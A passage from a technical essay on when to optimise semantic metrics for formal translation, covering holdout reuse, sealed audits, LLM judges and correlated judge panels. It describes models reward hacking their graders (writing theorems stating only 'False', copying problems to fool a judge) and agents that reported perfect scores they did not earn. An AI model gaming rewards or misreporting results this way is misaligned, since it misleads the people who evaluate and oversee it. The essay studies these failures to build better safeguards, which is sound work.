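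*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, a method for getting more use from hidden cases by revealing less about them. The developer never sees the hidden cases and can query them only through an algorithm, which compares a system's score on the development cases with its score on the hidden ones. If the two scores are close, the algorithm reveals only that. If they are far apart, it returns the score on the hidden cases with random noise added.

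A confirmation gives the developer only one bit of information, which is almost nothing to exploit. The number of questions the algorithm can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden cases, as long as the number of failed comparisons grows no faster than the square of the number of cases.

In practice, overfitting to hidden cases has often been mild even without such protection. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on image and language tasks. They chose settings such as the learning rate either on a validation set or, against textbook rules, directly on the test set. Using the test set raised the average score by 0.1 to 2.8 points. In 35 of 40 combinations of model and task, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

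When every model had the same advantage, only two pairs of near-equal models swapped places in the rankings. But 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival when each was the only one with the advantage. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) similarly found no harm from over-tuning in about 60% of the runs it analysed.

These results are only partly reassuring for semantic metrics. Fregonara and colleagues tried 30 random settings at a time, without using earlier results to choose later ones, whereas a developer or an AI agent learns from each score. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that benchmarks with many possible answers are harder to overfit, but a semantic metric often gives only a yes or no. Hidden sets of human-checked translations also tend to be small, such as the 50 items in the stance study.

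Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, ask whether hidden cases can stay reliable even when used as a training reward. They reward an agent for each reduction in its error on a fixed, hidden set and penalize it for each increase. The total reward is always the starting error minus the final error, so an agent can't collect reward indefinitely by getting worse and then better again. When they removed the penalties, an agent that did this accumulated a reward of 1.4 while its real performance slightly declined.

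With a finite hidden set, the apparent improvement can exceed the true one by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest difference between hidden-set error and true error for any version the agent could reach. For a score between 0 and 1, 1,000 possible versions and 500 hidden cases, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.21 with 95% confidence. Ten times as many cases would reduce it to 0.07. If the agent can reach a neural network that can memorise the hidden cases, Δ becomes so large that the limit is no longer useful.

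Mittal and Gupta also used 8,000 queries to attack a hidden set of 200 cases. Their limit for acceptable overstatement was 1.64, measured in units of prediction error.

| What the attacker receives | Average overstatement | Attacks that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score every time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| A score on a fresh random subset each time | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| A score only when it beats the previous best by a margin | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
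| A rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| A single score at the end | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

Fresh subsets were the weakest of the four defences, since they stayed within the limit but still left an overstatement of 1.37. A larger hidden set also helped. With exact scores, every attack succeeded against sets of 800 cases or fewer, and none did against sets of 3,200 or more.

"Goodhart-resistant" is too strong a term for what this proof establishes about a semantic metric. The proof guarantees that the agent really improved on whatever the hidden set measures. If that is an LLM judge's approval and the judge overrates stock phrases, an agent can earn every point without cheating by learning stock phrases. Keeping the cases hidden does not prevent such errors, which only a different metric or a person can catch.

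### A procedure for a held-out metric

Before looking at any results, the developer should write down the metric's exact version, prompt and thresholds, the groups to compare, and the result that would count as a problem. Particle physicists similarly develop an analysis on simulated data, test it by injecting known signals, and apply it to the real data only when the method is final. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) uses this approach to test AI agents. An agent has up to seven and a half hours to build an analysis, which the evaluators then freeze and run on many hidden datasets with different true values.

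A translation team could also inject signals by planting known errors in some of the hidden items. At a 12.4% loss rate, a person would have to read about 400 random outputs to find 50 real losses, so measuring a detection rate from natural errors takes a lot of work. Planting errors takes little work, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. A smaller human-labelled sample, drawn from both flagged and unflagged outputs, can show whether the planted errors give a misleading detection rate.

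The team should lock away the hidden items, their labels and the metric's scores, preferably in the care of someone who does not work on the system. The metric can run every day without harm if nobody sees the results. Developers who see them will probably act on them, even if they don't mean to. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, advises consulting a test set as rarely as possible and keeping several, so that each can become an ordinary validation set after use. One look per release is a reasonable default, and the team should record every look and any decision that followed. If the team needs more frequent checks, it should see only a pass or fail.

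If the only problem is that a team has checked its results on the held-out cases too often, testing on new cases is enough to fix it. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) calls a hidden set a guardrail but not a full cure, because the set becomes part of the search when someone repeatedly revises a method in response to it.

The metric needs replacing if its detection rate on fresh human labels has fallen well below the original figure, if nearly all its scores are now near the top of the scale while people still find errors, or if something inside the loop now rewards the same features that the metric scores. When the translation model changes, the team should measure the metric's error rates again, because the new model's mistakes may be harder to detect. A team can move a retired metric into the loop as a filter or a reward, but then needs a different metric to measure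 the results.

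## When is it better to optimise the semantic metric after all?

Keeping a semantic metric out of the training or repair loop protects it as a measure, but it then can't directly improve the translations. The loop still optimises something else, usually a formal check, which doesn't measure meaning.

### The formal check is a proxy too

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, used GRPO to train small language models to translate mathematics into Lean, with 859 problems and no example translations. A translation earned the full reward of 1 if it compiled and an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, found that its conditions and conclusions matched the problem's, and 0 otherwise. The researchers then removed each check in turn to test what happens when training rewards only the other.

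When the reward used only the compiler, every output compiled but the judge accepted none. The model had learned to ignore the problem and write a simple, irrelevant statement. The published example is a theorem that states only "False", with a placeholder for the proof. When the reward used only the judge, the model copied the English problem into its answer. The judge accepted 74.7% of these outputs, but only 0.3% compiled and none passed both checks. When the reward used both, one model's share of ProofNet translations that passed both checks rose from 4.0% to 26.2%.

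So leaving meaning out of the reward can be much worse than including a noisy measure of it. But this result comes from training, which can push a model towards whatever output earns the reward most easily. A repair loop optimises less strongly, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments compiler feedback alone improved faithfulness.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the full method had trained the model to exploit its judge's errors. They reviewed 100 samples from their model and 100 from RAutoformalizer, an earlier system. Among the translations that compiled, the reviewers accepted 38.8% of their model's and 25.0% of RAutoformalizer's. A different judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 50.4% and 37.4%. It overrated both systems by about 12 points, so its errors did not favour the trained model, and the researchers concluded there was no evidence of reward hacking.

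That comparison could miss tricks that fool only DeepSeek-V3, the judge in the reward. Another test partly checks for this. When three judges graded one of the trained models on ProofNet, DeepSeek-V3 gave it the lowest score, the opposite of what exploitation would produce. The gain was less secure on 1,000 problems from textbooks outside the training data, where the same model led RAutoformalizer by 2.4 points according to Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.3 points, or three problems, according to DeepSeek-V3.

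Combining the checks removed the absurd outputs but left many ordinary errors. Even the translation Huang and colleagues use to illustrate the full method is wrong. The problem assumes that a function's imaginary part is constant. The Lean version assumes only that if the function has the same value at two points, its imaginary part is the same at both, which is true of every function.

### Training on a judge of meaning

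Chen and colleagues trained ReForm to write a Lean statement, criticise it and revise it in one continuous answer. ReForm received a reward if the final statement compiled and the judge CriticLean-14B rated it faithful. It received a separate reward for each critique that a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, rated accurate. Without that second reward, ReForm might have learned to write empty critiques.

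The table sets the reward judge's approval of ReForm-8B's final statements beside the human and evaluation-judge figures given earlier, in per cent.

| Who judged | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86.1 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, the evaluation judge | 87.7 | 65.6 |
| CriticLean-14B, the judge in the reward | 92.2 | 69.4 |

Training on a judge's verdicts does not have to make the judge unreliable. CriticLean's scores were six points too high on miniF2F and exactly right on ProofNet. Even the six-point error may have nothing to do with training, because CriticLean also scored a rival system, Goedel-Formalizer-V2-8B, about six points higher on miniF2F than Qwen3-235B did.

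The evidence that the reward made the translations better is weaker. With Qwen3-235B as the grader, reinforcement learning added 2.5 points on miniF2F and 3.3 on ProofNet, or about six problems on each. The gain was larger, at 7.9 points, on the 644 harder competition problems in PutnamBench. But Qwen3-235B had also graded critiques during training, so it was not fully independent, and nobody reports human grades for the model before reinforcement learning. The summarisation experiment, in which people rated the outputs of every version, is better evidence that optimising a semantic metric can help.

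A judge can even be worse at the task than the model it trains. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o graded a smaller model's solutions to calculus problems without seeing the correct answers. GPT-4o solved 42% of the problems in a university integration contest, while the smaller model solved 50% before training and 67% after. This is possible because checking an integral is easier than finding one.

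The same researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model grade its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, using four versions of the grading prompt. With the most explicit prompt, the model improved about as much as it did when an exact program supplied the rewards. With the other three, it learned to fool the judge, and its real performance suffered. The researchers could tell which prompt worked because a program could check every answer. A team training a translator has no such program. Checking a translation may also not be much easier than writing one, since the best judge on ConsistencyCheck was wrong about one pair in seven.

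### Acting on a finding without optimising the score

A diagnostic improves a system only if a team acts on it, and the team can do so without turning it into a target. The definition rules out the metric's influence only on the outputs it measured, so a team can study the results for one set of translations, change the system's design, and measure the new version on a fresh set.

Huang and colleagues similarly used their judge's error rate to decide how to use the judge. They gave Qwen2.5-7B deliberately corrupted translations and found that it rejected 79.7% of those based on ProofNet. They had considered using it to choose among eight candidates for each problem. If all eight were wrong and the judge's errors were independent, it would reject them all only 16% of the time (0.797 to the eighth power). So they selected the first candidate that compiled and had the judge grade only that one,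 without trying another if the judge rejected it.

The exemptions that turned into duties in the Texas experiment suggest another example. A team could send every flagged rule back until the flag disappeared, or it could read the flagged rules, notice the pattern, and give the schema a better way to express an exemption. A person can confirm that the schema change is right by reading the formulas, regardless of the NLI result. The change would also help unflagged rules with the same fault.

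This route relies far less on the metric, because each decision rests on hundreds of scores instead of one. It works only for errors with a common cause that someone can recognise, and it is slow. If a team tries many redesigns and keeps whichever lowers the flag rate, it is selecting on the score again.

### Rewarding agreement between runs

Some semantic metrics compare a system's outputs with one another instead of with a source. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, turned such a comparison into a reward for agents that handle tasks such as airline bookings. They ran an agent repeatedly from the same starting point and had GPT-4.1 compare the runs step by step. A pair of actions scored 0 if each entailed the other, 1 if they contradicted each other, and 0.5 otherwise, with later steps counting for less. They trained a small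 network to predict the total from the conversation so far, then used reinforcement learning to reward the agent for keeping the predicted disagreement low.

Across two benchmarks and four models, the variation in performance between repeated runs fell in seven of the eight settings, in one case by half. Average progress on the tasks rose in all eight, although the reward contained no information about which actions were right.

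In the eighth setting, variation relative to average performance rose by 14%. On one task there, average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 because the agent failed more often. A direct comparison of runs in that setting found as much disagreement as before training, so the reward had not reduced disagreement as intended.

Abichandani and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is not correctness and that their metric can't distinguish an agent that always fails from one that always succeeds. They think training avoided constant failure because it started with fairly competent agents and changed them only slightly. But their evaluation would have hidden some of these failures. To make variation comparable, they excluded any task on which one of the models made no progress, which would have included any task on which training had caused an agent to fail completely. The evaluation also used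 only eight tasks per benchmark for the older models.

A translator rewarded for agreement would lose nothing by omitting the red-light rule's exception every time. Agreement is a good reward only when it predicts correctness, and a developer can test that in advance. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. In one version, the only answer key was the model's own vote. Before training, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question and treated an answer as correct if at least 20 of them agreed on it.

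Over six combinations of model and dataset, training on the vote came within 0.2 points out of 100 of training on the real answers. The vote scored 3.4 points lower in one combination, where the model was overconfident and 29 of the 32 answers had to agree before they were right half the time. Raising the cut-off from 20 to 27 closed the gap. Finding the right cut-off takes a sample of questions with known answers, so the method still needs some human labels.

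### Which errors spread to new items?

Yue and Vance's experiments also show that a judge's mistakes do lasting damage mainly when they create patterns in what it rejects. The effect of those patterns carried over strongly to other questions. When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but very little of the effect carried over to others.

One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, in a training set of 750 questions. After training, Llama-3.1-8B replied "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the former capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. It still answered nearly all the questions about present-day countries. It had not forgotten the former capitals, since it got 94% of them right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

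To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only those 12 verdicts by hand. With a grader that accepted about as many answers as the real answer key, the refusal rate was 5% when they marked all 12 answers right and 90% when they marked all 12 wrong. The problem was not visible in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate.

A judge of translations could cause similar damage. If it tended to reject correct formulas that contain exemptions, a translator might learn to omit exemptions when translating statutes that were not in its training data. Nobody has tested this, and when Yue and Vance tried one different kind of task, the judge's rejections did not cluster by category. But the precaution they recommend takes little effort. Before training, a developer runs the judge on answers that the untrained model gives consistently, or that an audit has found correct, and counts the rejections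 by kind of question. After training, the developer counts the model's failures by the same kinds of question.

### What each safeguard achieves

Requiring both a formal and a semantic check has the clearest support, because in *FormaRL* each check ruled out the absurd outputs that satisfied the other. *JURY-RL* (2026) also requires a proof. It selects an answer by majority vote over the model's own samples, a program formalises the answer, an LLM checks the formalisation, and a prover must then prove it. If the formalisation fails, the system uses a different reward and does not treat the answer as proved, so the failure slows learning but does not cause a false answer to be accepted as proved. The LLM checker is the weak point. On a set of competition problems, it accepted 94.9% of the consistent formalisations, but the published figures imply that it also accepted roughly half of the inconsistent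 ones. Those can do harm only if the prover proves them.

Limiting the number of candidates reduces overstatement only slowly. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that if a judge's errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the expected overstatement for the best of *K* candidates is at most proportional to √log *K*. Going from 100 candidates to 10 lowers that bound by only 29%. A cap on rounds helps more when the errors have a heavier tail.

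The evidence is mixed on whether training should penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. Without such a penalty, Yue and Vance's models changed between 22% and 94% of their answers to new questions, and accuracy fell by half in two runs with a lenient judge. But Huang and colleagues also used no penalty and found no hacking, and in the summarisation experiment the weak penalty gave better results than the strong one. The penalty protects against a bad judge but reduces the improvement available from a good one.

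#### Several judges

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they make many of the same mistakes. If every judge's errors vary equally and have an average correlation of ρ, then *J* judges are worth

*J* / [1 + (*J* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. *RoPoLL* (2026) gives 0.3 to 0.5 as the usual range for the correlation between different language models, so even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only two or three independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found much the same on NLI questions. Nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, and the panel was not meaningfully better than its best member. With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges would lower Afrin and Shihab's limit on overstatement by about a third, compared with two thirds if their errors were independent.

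Training experiments support the same conclusion. A majority vote of five judges still rejected 10 or 11 of Yue and Vance's 12 former capitals, and the trained models then refused 85% and 95% of that category. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on the average verdict of four different models, including itself. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

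Agreement among the judges doesn't show that they are right. Afrin and Shihab prove that the panel's scores alone can never be used to detect a shared error, because if every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores look exactly like those for a better answer. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as human labels.

#### Refreshing the judge

Retraining a judge on the system's latest outputs should help with outputs unlike those in its original training data, but there is little direct evidence that this works. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes one system, WebRL, that does this, but calls keeping judges reliable under sustained optimisation an open problem. Patching known flaws one at a time may not be enough either, since it only briefly delayed exploitation in experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

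An updated judge also needs to be tested on data that wasn't used to tune it. Wahi tuned a judge on 15 software directories until its ratings exactly matched the human ratings in 80% of cases, but on the full set of 54 directories they matched in only 51.9%.

Choosing a more robust judge from the start may be more effective. Lyu and colleagues' most resistant judge was a model with only half a billion parameters, built to compare an answer with a reference. It accepted each of the 14 flawed patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model learned to exploit it. However, in translation there is rarely a reference to compare with.

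#### A sealed second metric

A sealed metric is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the metric being optimised. *MathForm* (2026), which describes another autoformaliser, used separate judges for building the training data, computing the reward and running the final evaluation, and compared all three on 200 expert-labelled translations. Its developers chose the training-data judge from a different model family than the translator, to avoid favouritism. But the reward and evaluation judges were two sizes of the same model, gpt-oss, so the evaluation could easily make the same mistakes as the reward.

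*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a large judge out of training, then gives it two answers to the same question, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. This directly tests whether the outputs improved, and any quirk of the judge that affects both answers equally cancels out.

An even simpler precaution is to include an item that no system can legitimately pass. Wahi's 47 contract cases included one by accident. Some optimised agents reported a perfect score on all 47, but the same instructions scored 68.1% in a clean sandbox without tools. A translation team could include a rule that its schema can't express and treat any pass as a warning.

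### When to optimise and when to hold back

The kind of error matters more than the judge's overall accuracy. Scattered mistakes are usually tolerable, as in the benign form of Goodhart's law. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the system can produce, or fall on one kind of item, that is a reason not to optimise the metric until they are fixed. Checking for known patterns is practical, since Lyu and colleagues estimated how often a model produced them using only about 5% as many answers as a training run.

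Optimising a noisy metric is safer over a few rounds of repair than over a long training run, and adding a semantic judge to Sage's loop did no visible harm. Training offers larger gains but needs a better judge and regular checks with a different measure.

Optimising the metric on hard items offers a larger possible gain but is also more dangerous. ReForm's reinforcement learning helped most on the hardest problems, where the model had most to learn. But Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, and judges are less accurate on advanced mathematics. A team could use the metric as the repair target for routine items and send difficult ones to people.

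The harm a missed error would do determines how far to optimise the metric. In the earlier retry example, 39 of every 100 first attempts are wrong. The table shows what happens to 100 items if the program retries until the judge passes a translation or the attempts run out.

| Attempts allowed | Wrong translations accepted | Items left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 39 |
| 3 | 11 | 13 |
| No limit | 19 | 0 |

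Each extra attempt saves human work and lets more errors through. Unlimited retries might suit a team producing practice problems for a theorem prover, where a wrong statement wastes only a little computing time. A team formalising traffic law should probably stop after the first failure and do the 39 reviews.

Finally, a team that can afford human checks has less need to reserve its metric for diagnosis, because people can measure the result instead. The smaller the gain, the more checks the team needs. If people grade 100 outputs from before optimisation and 100 from after, the margin of error on the difference is up to about 14 points, which is small enough to confirm an improvement like the 29-point gain in summarisation. Confirming a three-point gain, like ReForm's on ProofNet, would take several thousand grades on separate samples, or fewer if people graded the same problems both times.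 A team with a small budget for labels and only one semantic metric should therefore optimise that metric only if it expects a gain large enough for its human checks to confirm.
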